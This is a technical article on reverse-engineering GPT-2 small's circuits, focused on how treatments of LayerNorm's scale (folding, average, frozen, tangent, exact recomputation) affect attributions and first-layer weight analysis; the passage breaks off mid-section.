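# Reverse-engineering the circuits of GPT-2 small, with exact and linearised treatments of LayerNorm

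## GPT-2 small and what it means to reverse-engineer it

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI trained and released in 2019. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a score for every possible next fragment of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how such a network computes its output, by studying its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input). Researchers in this field have analysed GPT-2 small more often than almost any other model. They call the work reverse-engineering, by analogy with recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

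Most of the mathematics behind reverse-engineering GPT-2 small treats the model as a sum of parts. The model is close to such a sum, except at the 25 places where it applies LayerNorm, which divides a vector by the spread of its own entries. Many analyses treat LayerNorm as if it were linear. How much this matters depends on where LayerNorm sits in the network and on what a study is meant to explain, so this section starts with the model's architecture.

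### The parts of the model

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four sizes of GPT-2 on about 8 million documents, collected from links that Reddit users had rated well. The only training task was to predict the next token. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 text fragments. Common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. The model takes at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

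For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers in a learned table, the token embedding. It then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. The resulting vectors pass through 12 layers, each of which has an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, or from a token to itself. Each attention sublayer has 12 heads that run in parallel. The MLP works on every position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768.

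That function is the GELU, a smooth curve that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and approaches the identity for strongly positive ones. Many textbook networks use the ReLU instead, which is exactly zero for negative inputs and exactly the identity for positive ones. The difference matters for an exact account because a GELU neuron, unlike a ReLU neuron, has no region where it is exactly linear.

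After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final 768-number vector into 50,257 scores, or logits, one per vocabulary token. GPT-2 uses the transposed token embedding as this matrix rather than a separate one. The parameters divide up as follows.

| Part | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding, reused as unembedding | 768 × 50,257 | 38.6 million |
| Position embedding | 768 × 1,024 | 0.8 million |
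| Attention (144 heads) | three 64 × 768 matrices and one 768 × 64 matrix per head, plus biases | 28.3 million |
| MLPs (12) | 3,072 × 768 and 768 × 3,072 each, plus biases | 56.7 million |
| LayerNorms (25) | 768 weights and 768 biases each | 38,400 |

The 2019 paper lists GPT-2 small at 117 million parameters. OpenAI later said this was a counting error and corrected the figure to 124 million, but the old number is still used. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) gives both.

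### The residual stream

No layer replaces the vector that it receives. Each sublayer computes an output and adds it to what was already there. Interpretability researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream, and the name owes much of its currency to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a long paper from the AI company Anthropic that gave the field most of its working vocabulary. At position $i$, the stream after the last layer is

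$$x_i = e_i + p_i + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_i^{l,h} + m_i^{l}\Big) + \text{biases}$$

where $e_i$ and $p_i$ are the token and position embeddings, $a_i^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_i^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Leaving the attention layers' constant output biases aside, this is a sum of 158 vectors.

Programmers usually implement attention by stacking the results of the 12 heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the 12 products. The additive form runs slower on a graphics processor, but it lets a researcher examine what a single head contributed.

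A second consequence is that any two components can interact directly, however many layers lie between them. Multiplying an earlier component's output matrix by a later one's input matrix gives what the framework calls virtual weights, which measure how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one wrote. But the stream has only 768 dimensions to carry everything that 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons pass to one another, which is one reason the raw vector is hard to interpret without splitting it into its sources.

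### One head as two matrices

An attention head has four weight matrices: $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each 64 × 768, and $W_O$, which is 768 × 64. Standard descriptions run through queries, keys and values in turn. The 2021 framework multiplies the matrices together in pairs instead:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Both products are 768 × 768, but neither can have rank above 64, because everything passes through the head's 64 internal dimensions. Without biases and LayerNorm, the output of the head at position $i$ is

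$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines how much weight position $i$ gives to each earlier position $j$. Softmax turns the QK scores into positive weights that add up to one. The OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from $j$ to $i$. If a researcher records the attention weights $A$ in one run and holds them constant in a second, the rest of the head is a linear function of its input.

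In the first layer of a simplified model, the residual stream contains only token embeddings, so $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ can each be expanded into a table over pairs of vocabulary tokens. $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ gives the attention score for every pair, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of another. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

### What the 2021 framework found, and what it left out

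Elhage and colleagues trained toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, rather than analysing GPT-2. In the one-layer model, they could expand the whole computation into a sum of paths from input token to output logit. One path depends only on the current token and approximates the statistics of word pairs. Every other path runs through a head and links an earlier token, the current token and a candidate for the next. 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, raising the probability of whatever token they attended to, according to a summary statistic that they treat with some caution. The weights also explained a kind of mistake. A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay", because its two matrices cannot represent the three-way combination.

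In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The paper's best-known discovery is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It depends on a first-layer head that marks each position with the identity of the preceding token. The mechanism worked even on repeated strings of random tokens, where word statistics don't help. Anthropic later found a bug in the code that produced the paper's diagram of which heads feed into which. The corrected diagram still showed the connection between these two heads, with more composition around it than in the original.

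The paper simplifies the transformer considerably. It describes removing the MLPs as a very substantive change and a major weakness of the work. It ranks omitting biases and LayerNorm among the more superficial changes, made for clarity. An extra dimension that always equals one can absorb the biases. For LayerNorm, an appendix argues that everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which neighbouring matrices can absorb. The division then acts as a variable reweighting of the paths that run through that LayerNorm. The appendix concedes that this makes it harder to compare the importance of paths through different sets of layers.

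The argument is algebraically correct, but it suits the toy models better than GPT-2 small. In the toy models, position information is never added to the residual stream, so the input to the first LayerNorm is only a token embedding, and one can normalise the embedding table once and then omit the step. In GPT-2 small, the input is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so there are about 51 million possible inputs.

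### Where LayerNorm sits

Radford and colleagues placed a LayerNorm at the input of every sublayer and one more before the unembedding, which gives 2 × 12 + 1 = 25. None of them acts on the stream itself. A sublayer takes a normalised copy of the stream, computes on the copy, and adds its output to the original:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\,\text{LN}(x)$$

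The sum of 158 vectors is exact, but the model applies LayerNorm before using it. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the stream's 768 entries at that position. This standard deviation, called the LayerNorm scale, depends on every component that has written to the stream.

In an invented example, the stream has four numbers. Component A writes (1, −1, 0, 0), component B writes (0, 0, 3, −3), and the logit of interest is the first number minus the second. With A alone, the scale is 0.71 and the logit is 2.83. Adding B raises the scale to 2.24 and lowers the logit to 0.89. B therefore removes more than two thirds of the logit, an effect we would miss if we looked only at its own output, which adds nothing to the first two numbers. We also can't say how much A contributed without specifying what happens to the scale.

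The same happens at the input to each of the 24 sublayers, with a separate scale at every position. A 15-token prompt therefore has 375 scales, including those of the final LayerNorm. Each attention score contains two scale factors, one from the attending position and one from the position it attends to.

### What a circuit explanation claims

The word "circuit" also has a broader meaning than the two matrix products of a head. Faumi and Sumanathilaka define a circuit as "a minimal subgraph causally sufficient for a given behaviour", meaning a subset of heads and MLPs, with the connections between them, that produces the behaviour by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to a 2020 research programme on image networks, which described those networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms.

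A circuit explanation therefore involves two claims that can fail separately. The causal claim is that these components suffice for the behaviour and the rest of the model hardly matters to it. The interpretive claim is that each component has a job a person can state, such as "find the repeated name". A list of heads might pass every causal test and still leave the algorithm unclear, while a good description of the algorithm might cover only some of the components that matter.

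Complete reverse-engineering would go much further than a collection of circuits, because it would explain what the model does on any input, including untried ones. Elhage and colleagues hoped that such knowledge could explain known safety problems in language models and perhaps help to anticipate new ones. They claimed to understand their own one-layer model only in a qualified sense. It had no more algorithmic mystery left than a giant linear regression or a large database, but it contained far too much for anyone to hold in their head. Rewriting a network exactly is different from summarising it briefly enough to be useful, and nobody has done either for GPT-2 small as a whole.

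Researchers usually start with either a behaviour or the weights. In the first approach, they trace a behaviour through the running model by altering activations one component at a time and watching the output. The standard case is indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence about two people with the right name. This ties each finding to something the model visibly does, but covers only the kind of sentence tested. In the second approach, they pick a layer, multiply out its weight matrices and look for structure in the products. The results are not tied to a set of prompts, but it can be hard to tell what they are useful for. The method also gets harder with depth, because the input to a later layer is no longer a simple function of one token.

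LayerNorm complicates both tracing a behaviour and reading weights, but in different ways. Researchers tracing a behaviour have a real input, so they can measure LayerNorm's scale, but they must decide how to treat it once they have removed a component. The scale depends on the input, so researchers working from the weights alone have to bound it, average it, or find a question whose answer does not depend on it.

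### Why this model

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model over fears of malicious use, and offered researchers a much smaller one instead. That model, GPT-2 small, is now among the easiest to obtain. Hugging Face, the main public host for open models, offers the weights in its *gpt2* repository under the permissive MIT licence, and its *GPT-2* model card lists about 10.1 million downloads in a single month.

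GPT-2 small's size also helps. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran all their experiments on one graphics card, using TransformerLens, a software library that exposes a model's internal activations, and a set of feature dictionaries that other researchers had already trained on GPT-2 small. The strongest attraction may now be the accumulated results. *What Survives Distillation?* compares GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it, and the comparison is only possible because earlier work had mapped two circuits in the larger model. Accuracy on indirect object identification fell from 94.8% in GPT-2 small to 35.2% in DistilGPT-2, worse than guessing between the two names. On a task about which of two years is later, it fell only from 94.0% to 87.3%. The paper calls these two circuits among the most causally validated in any language model. That fairly describes how much attention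 they have had, but not necessarily how well they stand up to stricter tests.

Other work uses GPT-2 small to test automated methods for finding circuits. *MechRL* (2026) trained a single reinforcement-learning policy to find circuits for twelve of the model's behaviours, and it cites earlier manual studies of how GPT-2 handles acronyms, gendered pronouns and verb conjugation.

Relying on GPT-2 small as the standard example can mislead, because its circuits are specific to its weights and are not determined by its architecture and behaviour together. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. To find the smallest set of heads that carried the choice of name, the paper replaced the activations of chosen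 sets with those from a different prompt. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other five models needed two.

GPT-2 small is also far less capable than current models. It was weak even in 2019, scoring 46% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 63% for the largest GPT-2. GPT-3, itself long out of date, has 96 layers, while GPT-2 small has 12. GPT-2 small was not trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. In one example on its Hugging Face card, it continues the prompt "Hello, I'm a language model," with "a language for thinking, a language for expressing thoughts."

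GPT-2 small differs from many newer models in more than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit across six models and found that the attention design predicted the shape of a circuit better than the parameter count did. When several heads shared their keys and values, as in many newer models, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and disabling those heads broke the circuit cleanly. When each head had its own keys and values, as in GPT-2 small, circuits were more diffuse and changed more with the input. The sample is small, but it suggests that findings from GPT-2 small may transfer poorly even to newer models of similar size.

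## What in LayerNorm is linear and what is not

LayerNorm does four things to the 768 numbers it receives. It subtracts their mean, divides by the scale, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{s} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}(x_i-\mu)^2 + \varepsilon}$$

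Here $H$ is the width of the vector (768 in GPT-2 small), $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of $H$ ones, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when all the entries are equal. It rarely matters, and most formulas below omit it.

A function is linear when its output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of its outputs for each input. If LayerNorm were linear, a researcher could split the residual stream into its 158 vectors and follow each one through the next matrix. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by fixed weights are both linear, and the bias only adds a constant. Dividing by $s$ is not linear, because $s$ depends on the whole input. For example, doubling $x$ also doubles $s$, so the output doesn't change.

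### Folding

Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, $C = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}/H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the learned weights is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, $\text{diag}(\gamma)$. So

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,x}{s} + \beta$$

In GPT-2 small, the output of a LayerNorm always goes straight into a matrix multiplication. If that matrix is $W$ and its bias is $b$, then

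$$W\,\text{LN}(x) + b = \underbrace{W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C}_{\tilde W}\;\frac{x}{s} \;+\; \underbrace{W\beta + b}_{\tilde b}$$

Folding combines LayerNorm's learned weights, biases and centring step with the linear layer that follows, without approximation. The learned weights rescale the columns of $W$, and the centring matrix then subtracts each row's mean from that row, giving $\tilde W$. Multiplying the learned biases by the original $W$ and adding $b$ gives $\tilde b$. Neither $\tilde W$ nor $\tilde b$ depends on the input, so a program can compute them once and discard the originals.

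TransformerLens folds LayerNorm by default when it loads GPT-2 small. Since every LayerNorm discards the mean of the stream, the library also subtracts the mean from everything that writes to the stream: the embeddings, and the output matrices and biases of heads and MLPs. The stream then always has mean zero, and $s$ is the root mean square of its entries. The library also makes the logits average to zero across the vocabulary, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount and so doesn't change the model's probabilities.

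Folding has a side effect specific to GPT-2. The final LayerNorm's weights go into the unembedding but not the token embedding, so the two no longer match. The unembedding also gains a bias for each vocabulary token.

We fold before reading any weights because the split of scale between $\gamma$ and $W$ is arbitrary. If we doubled one entry of $\gamma$ and the same entry of $\beta$, then halved the matching column of $W$, the model would compute the same function. A single entry of $W$ therefore means little on its own, since a small one may be multiplied by a large LayerNorm weight. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that training without LayerNorm's learned weights and biases maintained or improved performance on six of eight datasets, which is consistent with this redundancy.

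In an attention head, folding leaves a score with two divisors. Up to terms that are the same for every attended position, which softmax ignores, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\left(\frac{x_i^{\top}\,\tilde W_Q^{\top}\tilde W_K\, x_j}{s_i\, s_j} + \frac{\tilde b_Q^{\top}\,\tilde W_K\, x_j}{s_j}\right)$$

The attending position's scale, $s_i$, works like a temperature on the first term. When $s_i$ is large, the first term varies less between attended positions, so the second term, which is the same for every attending position, has more influence. The OV circuit has only one divisor, $s_j$, because the head copies $\tilde W_V\, x_j / s_j$ from each position it attends to.

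Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that LayerNorm and RMSNorm are equivalent after folding, so what follows about the division also applies to those models.

### Six treatments of the scale

After everything else has been folded, $s$ still has to be dealt with. A small example shows how much the choice of treatment matters. Let the stream be $x = (3, 1, -1, -3)$, with all learned weights equal to 1 and all biases 0. Its mean is zero and its scale is $s = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$. The output of interest is the first entry of the normalised vector minus the last, which is $6/2.236 = 2.683$. One component wrote $c = (2, 0, 0, -2)$, and the rest of the stream sums to $d = (1, 1, -1, -1)$.

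The table shows each part's contribution to the output of 2.683 under six treatments. For the average scale, we assume that $s$ is 2 on typical inputs.

| Treatment | Component $c$ | Rest $d$ | Sum | Correct for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore LayerNorm | 4 | 2 | 6 | a model without LayerNorm |
| Fold only | $4/s$ | $2/s$ | $6/s$ | signs and ratios at one position |
| Average scale | 2.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | a model with a constant scale |
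| Frozen scale | 1.789 | 0.894 | 2.683 | dividing up the actual output |
| Tangent approximation | 0.179 | −0.179 | 0 | very small changes |
| Exact recomputation | 0.683 | −0.145 | 0.538 | removing one part |

**Ignoring LayerNorm** means multiplying the raw residual stream by the raw matrix. In the example, this omits only the divisor. In GPT-2 small it would also omit $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which could give a contribution the wrong sign. Ignoring LayerNorm is harmless when explaining the architecture, as in the 2021 framework, but for calculations folding is just as easy and strictly better.

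**Folding only**, and leaving $s$ as an unknown positive number, is enough for many questions. All the components at one position share the same divisor, so $c$ contributes twice as much as $d$ whatever the scale is, and both push the output up. Questions that involve a bias can require the value of $s$, because the input to an MLP neuron is $\tilde w \cdot x/s + \tilde b$ (with $\tilde w$ the neuron's row of the folded matrix), and only the first term shrinks as $s$ grows. A neuron with a negative bias can therefore be active at a small scale and nearly inactive at a large one, even if the stream points in the same direction. Comparisons between positions or between layers also need the actual values of $s$.

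**The average scale** replaces $s$ with one number for all inputs, which makes all of LayerNorm linear and requires no particular prompt. It is exact if the model's scale is constant. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how close the average is to the true scale. Heimersheim reports that the scale in GPT-2 small varies little between inputs, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, where it tends to be much larger. These exceptions matter because most heads can attend to the first position. When he replaced every scale with an average at once, the model broke irreparably. Its loss stayed far above 20 or stopped being a valid number, whereas guessing uniformly among all 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. He could make all the scales constant only by retraining the model as he replaced them a few at a time.

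**The frozen scale** is the $s$ that the model computed on the actual input, held fixed while components change. Using it divides every part of the stream by the same number the model used, so the contributions add up to the real output, 1.789 + 0.894 = 2.683. This is the right treatment for splitting an output the model has already produced into contributions, as direct logit attribution does. Researchers use "freezing LayerNorm" to mean either this or using the average scale.

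The frozen scale is the wrong one for predicting the effect of a removal. Without $c$, the stream is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, its scale drops from 2.236 to 1, and the output is 2. Removing $c$ therefore lowers the output by 0.683, while the frozen scale predicts a drop of 1.789. The prediction for $d$ is worse. The frozen scale predicts a drop of 0.894, but removing $d$ raises the output by 0.145, because the parts of $d$ that don't affect the reading were increasing the divisor.

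Exact recomputation gets these removals right by definition, since it takes the component out and calculates LayerNorm again. However, the resulting effects don't sum to the output. Removing $c$ lowers the output of 2.683 by 0.683 and removing $d$ raises it by 0.145, so together they account for only 0.538. The effects also depend on order. If $d$ is removed first, the output rises to 2.828, and removing $c$ then lowers it to zero. In general, no formula can give contributions that both sum to the output and predict the effects of removals.

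### The derivative of LayerNorm

The tangent approximation uses the slope of LayerNorm at the actual input. To get the slope, write $z = (x - \mu\mathbf{1})/s$ for the normalised vector and change $x$ by a small amount $dx$. The numerator changes by $C\,dx$. The scale changes by $ds = z^{\top}dx/H$, so a change increases the scale to the extent that it points the same way as $z$. By the quotient rule,

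$$dz = \frac{C\,dx}{s} - \frac{z\,ds}{s} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{s}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}}{H} - \frac{zz^{\top}}{H}\right)$$

Xu and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix, along with the version in which the scale is held constant. Holding the scale constant removes only the last term, so the frozen scale and the tangent approximation differ only by $zz^{\top}/H$.

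The matrix in brackets removes two directions from any change: the all-ones direction, which centring deletes, and the direction of the stream itself, along which a change only alters the stream's length. LayerNorm divides what remains by $s$. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive a bound for a method of training deep transformers: LayerNorm can't amplify a small change by more than its largest learned weight (in absolute value) divided by $s$. Small changes to the stream therefore have little effect on the next sublayer's input at positions where $s$ is large, such as the first position in GPT-2 small.

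Applied to a component $c$, and with the biases at zero, the derivative gives a simple relation between the two estimates:

$$\text{tangent}(c) = \text{frozen}(c) - \text{output} \times \frac{\tilde x^{\top} c}{\tilde x^{\top}\tilde x}, \qquad \tilde x = Cx$$

The fraction is the component's share of the stream, measured along the stream's direction. In the example it is 12/20 = 0.6 for $c$ and 8/20 = 0.4 for $d$. The tangent contribution of $c$ is therefore 1.789 − 0.6 × 2.683 = 0.179, and that of $d$ is 0.894 − 0.4 × 2.683 = −0.179. A component's tangent contribution is positive if its share of the output is larger than its share of the stream.

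The correction matters even in a stream with 158 parts, where each part is small. The shares in the relation add up to one, so the corrections add up to the whole output, just as the frozen contributions do, and making every component smaller shrinks both alike. The correction is negligible only when a component is almost perpendicular to the stream, or when the output itself is near zero, as it is for the difference between two tokens to which the model assigns about equal probability. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average error of the frozen scale is 49% of the true direct effect for GPT-2 small's attention heads.

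The tangent approximation is accurate for small changes. Removing one hundredth of $c$ lowers the output by 0.0018, as the derivative predicts, while the frozen-scale estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. For the removal of all of $c$, the derivative predicts a drop of 0.179, but the actual drop is 0.683. The derivative is too low because it is measured at the actual input, where the output has saturated. Doubling $c$ would raise the output only from 2.683 to 2.774, and no multiple of $c$ could raise it past 2.828. The curve gets steeper as $c$ shrinks, and when $c$ is gone, the slope is more than eleven times its value at the actual input.

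The table's sum column is zero because LayerNorm's output doesn't change when the stream is rescaled. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) proves the general result. If $f(\lambda x) = f(x)$ for every positive $\lambda$, then differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$ gives $x^{\top}\nabla f(x) = 0$. The left-hand side is the sum of the tangent contributions of all the parts of $x$. Attribution patching uses the same derivative, so it also estimates zero effect through LayerNorm for changes along the stream's own direction.

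Researchers who explain predictions by ranking input words ran into the same problem. A popular method, gradient × input, multiplies each input number by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Many users expect these products to add up to the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proves that LayerNorm preserves only a fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + s_0^2)$ of the total, where $s_0^2$ is the variance of the input. With a variance of 5 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, that is two parts in a million. The paper calls this relevance collapse and fixes it by treating both the scale and the attention weights as constants during the gradient calculation. For LayerNorm, this is the same as freezing the scale. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) confirms that this change makes LayerNorm linear and leaves its output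 the same.

Ali and colleagues found that the remedy beat existing methods on most of their tasks, which included text, images and molecules. This is evidence that frozen contributions rank inputs well, but not that they accurately predict the effect of removing one component. The restored sum isn't evidence of that either, because the remedy guarantees it by construction.

The missing term also matters during training. Xu and colleagues trained networks with the usual LayerNorm output but treated the mean and the scale as constants when computing gradients. These networks did worse than ones trained with the full derivative on six of eight datasets, and training diverged on English–German translation. GPT-2 small was trained with the full derivative, so its training accounted for each component's effect on the scale, even where an analysis of the finished model leaves that effect out.

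### LayerNorm as a computing element

LayerNorm's division complicates the analysis, but it might also implement part of the model's algorithm. If so, treating it as linear would hide that part as well as distort the sizes of contributions.

*Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a 2022 study by the AI safety company Conjecture, showed that LayerNorm can in principle perform nonlinear computation. After folding, LayerNorm rescales every vector to the same length, and the layers before it can stretch or shift the data first. Suppose the data lie on a circle. If we stretch the circle sideways and then normalise, the points bunch up at the left and right ends. This approximates a sign function, which could turn a temperature into "hot" or "cold". If we instead shift the circle sideways before normalising, it folds over on itself, and points from opposite sides end up close together. This works like an absolute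 value, and could separate extreme temperatures of either kind from ordinary ones.

Conjecture then trained small networks with normalisation as their only nonlinearity. One, three units wide, learned to separate two classes of points that wind around each other in a spiral. Another had to classify points from a sphere cut into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes. Over several layers, it folded the sphere until a flat plane could almost separate the classes. Such a network can also learn to recognise handwritten digits. A purely linear network could solve neither the spiral nor the sphere, however many layers it had, so the division in LayerNorm must have made the separation possible. The study shows what LayerNorm can do and leaves its role in large language models to future research. GPT-2 small also has GELU neurons and softmax for the same purposes, and the toy results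 give no reason to expect it to learn to use LayerNorm instead.

LayerNorm may help attention in a transformer. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) splits LayerNorm into two geometric steps. Centring projects each vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector. Division then gives it a length of exactly $\sqrt{H}$, about 27.7 in GPT-2 small. Every normalised vector therefore lies on a sphere, and the mean and length of the original are lost. *Re-Introducing LayerNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes the operation in the same terms.

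Brody and colleagues argue that centring makes it easy to attend to everything equally. A query along the all-ones vector scores zero against every centred vector, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. They tested this on a task that requires averaging, finding the most frequent of 20 token types in a sequence of 50. A one-layer transformer of width 8 learned to point its queries in that direction. Without centring, it also solved the task but needed three times as many training steps. Because centring is linear, it can be folded into the weights, so this benefit affects how easily a model learns but not what it can compute once trained.

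For a given query, an attention score is a linear function of the attended vector, so a vector inside the convex hull of the others can never get the highest score. Brody and colleagues call such a vector unselectable. LayerNorm's division prevents this by putting the vectors on a sphere, where each one gets the highest score from a query that points straight at it. In a four-layer model with GPT-2's architecture but a width of 8, between 32% and 51% of the vectors in each layer were unselectable without the division, and none were with it.

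Much of this may not apply to GPT-2 small, and Brody and colleagues say that the effects show mainly in small models. With more dimensions, a vector is less likely to fall inside the region spanned by the rest, so there are fewer such cases for the division to prevent. The guarantee is also weaker for a real attention head because it assumes a query that can point anywhere in the full space. A head in GPT-2 small projects vectors from 768 dimensions to 64 before comparing positions. After that projection, a vector that lay on a sphere in the full space can fall inside the region spanned by the rest.

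According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), LayerNorm complicates some proofs about what transformers can express and is essential to others. In GPT-2, the best evidence that the division is useful concerns the model's confidence. Baroni and colleagues examined three neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, that affect all the logits about equally. Holding each neuron at its average value worsened the original model's predictions but had no effect in a version fine-tuned to work with constant scales. These neurons seem to act by writing to the residual stream and so changing the final scale, which divides every logit. In an analysis with a frozen scale, they would appear to have almost no effect.

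## Reading the first layer from its weights

The first attention layer is the only part of GPT-2 small whose possible inputs a researcher can list in full. At each position, the residual stream is the sum of one token embedding and one position embedding, with no information yet from other positions. This layer should therefore be the best candidate for an explanation from weights alone, with an exact treatment of LayerNorm.

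Several people have tried to read the first layer from its weights, and they treated the LayerNorm scale differently. One analyst worked through the layer's 12 heads by hand and averaged away part of the scale. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exact scale. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) uses an approximation that is exact at the attending position and less accurate further away. All of them number the heads from 0 to 11, so we can compare their findings head by head.

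### How the model stores position

Each of the position embedding's 768 columns is a curve showing how much the embedding adds to one dimension of the residual stream at each position. The hand analyst sorted the columns by size and found mostly two kinds of curve among the largest 60. Some rise or fall in almost a straight line. Others resemble sine waves made of nearly straight pieces, with a period of 512 tokens, half the context window. The phases of these waves are spread almost evenly over the whole period. The curves sometimes behave quite differently over the first ten or so positions.

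So the model stores rather little information about position, and repeats it many times. The analyst guessed that this protects against dropout, which set a random 10% of the entries to zero during training. That is plausible, but the analyst had no proof.

The token embedding makes little use of the dimensions that carry position. The analyst checked this with a singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions of a matrix by how much of the matrix they account for. The 50 or so most positional dimensions lie almost entirely within the 100 least important directions of the token embedding.

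A second check measured the running model's loss after removing parts of the embeddings. For a chosen cutoff $k$, the analyst zeroed the position embedding outside the $k$ most positional dimensions, the token embedding inside them, or both. Restricting the position embedding to 60 dimensions left the loss almost unchanged. Zeroing the token embedding in more and more dimensions raised the loss, and making both changes raised it by roughly the sum of the two separate increases.

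Deleting token information from only the 30 or so most positional dimensions made the model slightly better, which is surprising because training should already have found that improvement. The analyst's explanation is that GPT-2 reuses its token embedding as the unembedding. Those dimensions are useful for the output but add noise to the position signal at the input. Training could not change one copy without the other, but the edit changed only the input copy.

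By this count, about 55 dimensions carry position, about 670 carry tokens, and about 40 in between matter little for either. This division is useful for LayerNorm because the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. If tokens and positions occupy different dimensions, their covariance is close to zero and the two variances add up. Kamoda and colleagues measured an average covariance size 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding.

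They also found that the position embedding has nearly the same variance at every position except the first, where it is exceptionally large, and the last, where it is unusually small. They suspect the small variance at the last position comes from a lack of training, because that position would have to predict a 1,025th token and the model's input holds only 1,024.

### From sixteen terms to eight

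Even if tokens and positions occupy separate dimensions, LayerNorm divides both by the same scale. The hand analyst therefore used a half-averaged scale. A token embedding's divisor combines its own variance with the average variance of all positions, and a position embedding's divisor combines its own variance with the average variance of all tokens. Each token and position then has a fixed normalised vector, and the input to attention is approximately the sum of the token's vector, the position's vector and the LayerNorm bias.

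An attention score compares a query, computed at the attending position, with a key, computed at a position it might attend to. In this scheme the query has four parts, which come from the token, the position, the LayerNorm bias and the head's own query bias. The key has four corresponding parts, so the score is a sum of 16 products. Eight of these involve the key's two constant parts, the LayerNorm bias and the key bias, so they are the same for every key and cancel in the softmax. They cancel exactly however the scale is treated, because LayerNorm adds its bias after dividing.

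Four of the remaining eight products involve the position of the key. For most heads, the two that come from the query's biases rise in a nearly straight line along the text. Since a head can't attend forwards, the highest point it can reach is the current position, so recent tokens tend to get more attention. The product of the two positions adds to this only slightly. In head 0, for a query at position 500, the bias products are more than 20 higher at position 500 than at position 150, while the position product has a bump only about 3 high near position 150. The query's token mostly makes the line a little steeper or flatter.

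The line is steepest in heads 3 and 7, and nearly as steep in head 4. Head 5 does not follow the pattern and favours the first position.

### One analyst's labels for the heads

The other four products involve the key's token. Tokens have no natural order, so the analyst had no curves to inspect and instead calculated the score for every pair of tokens. For each head, the analyst then took the query tokens with the widest range of scores and read through their highest-scoring keys.

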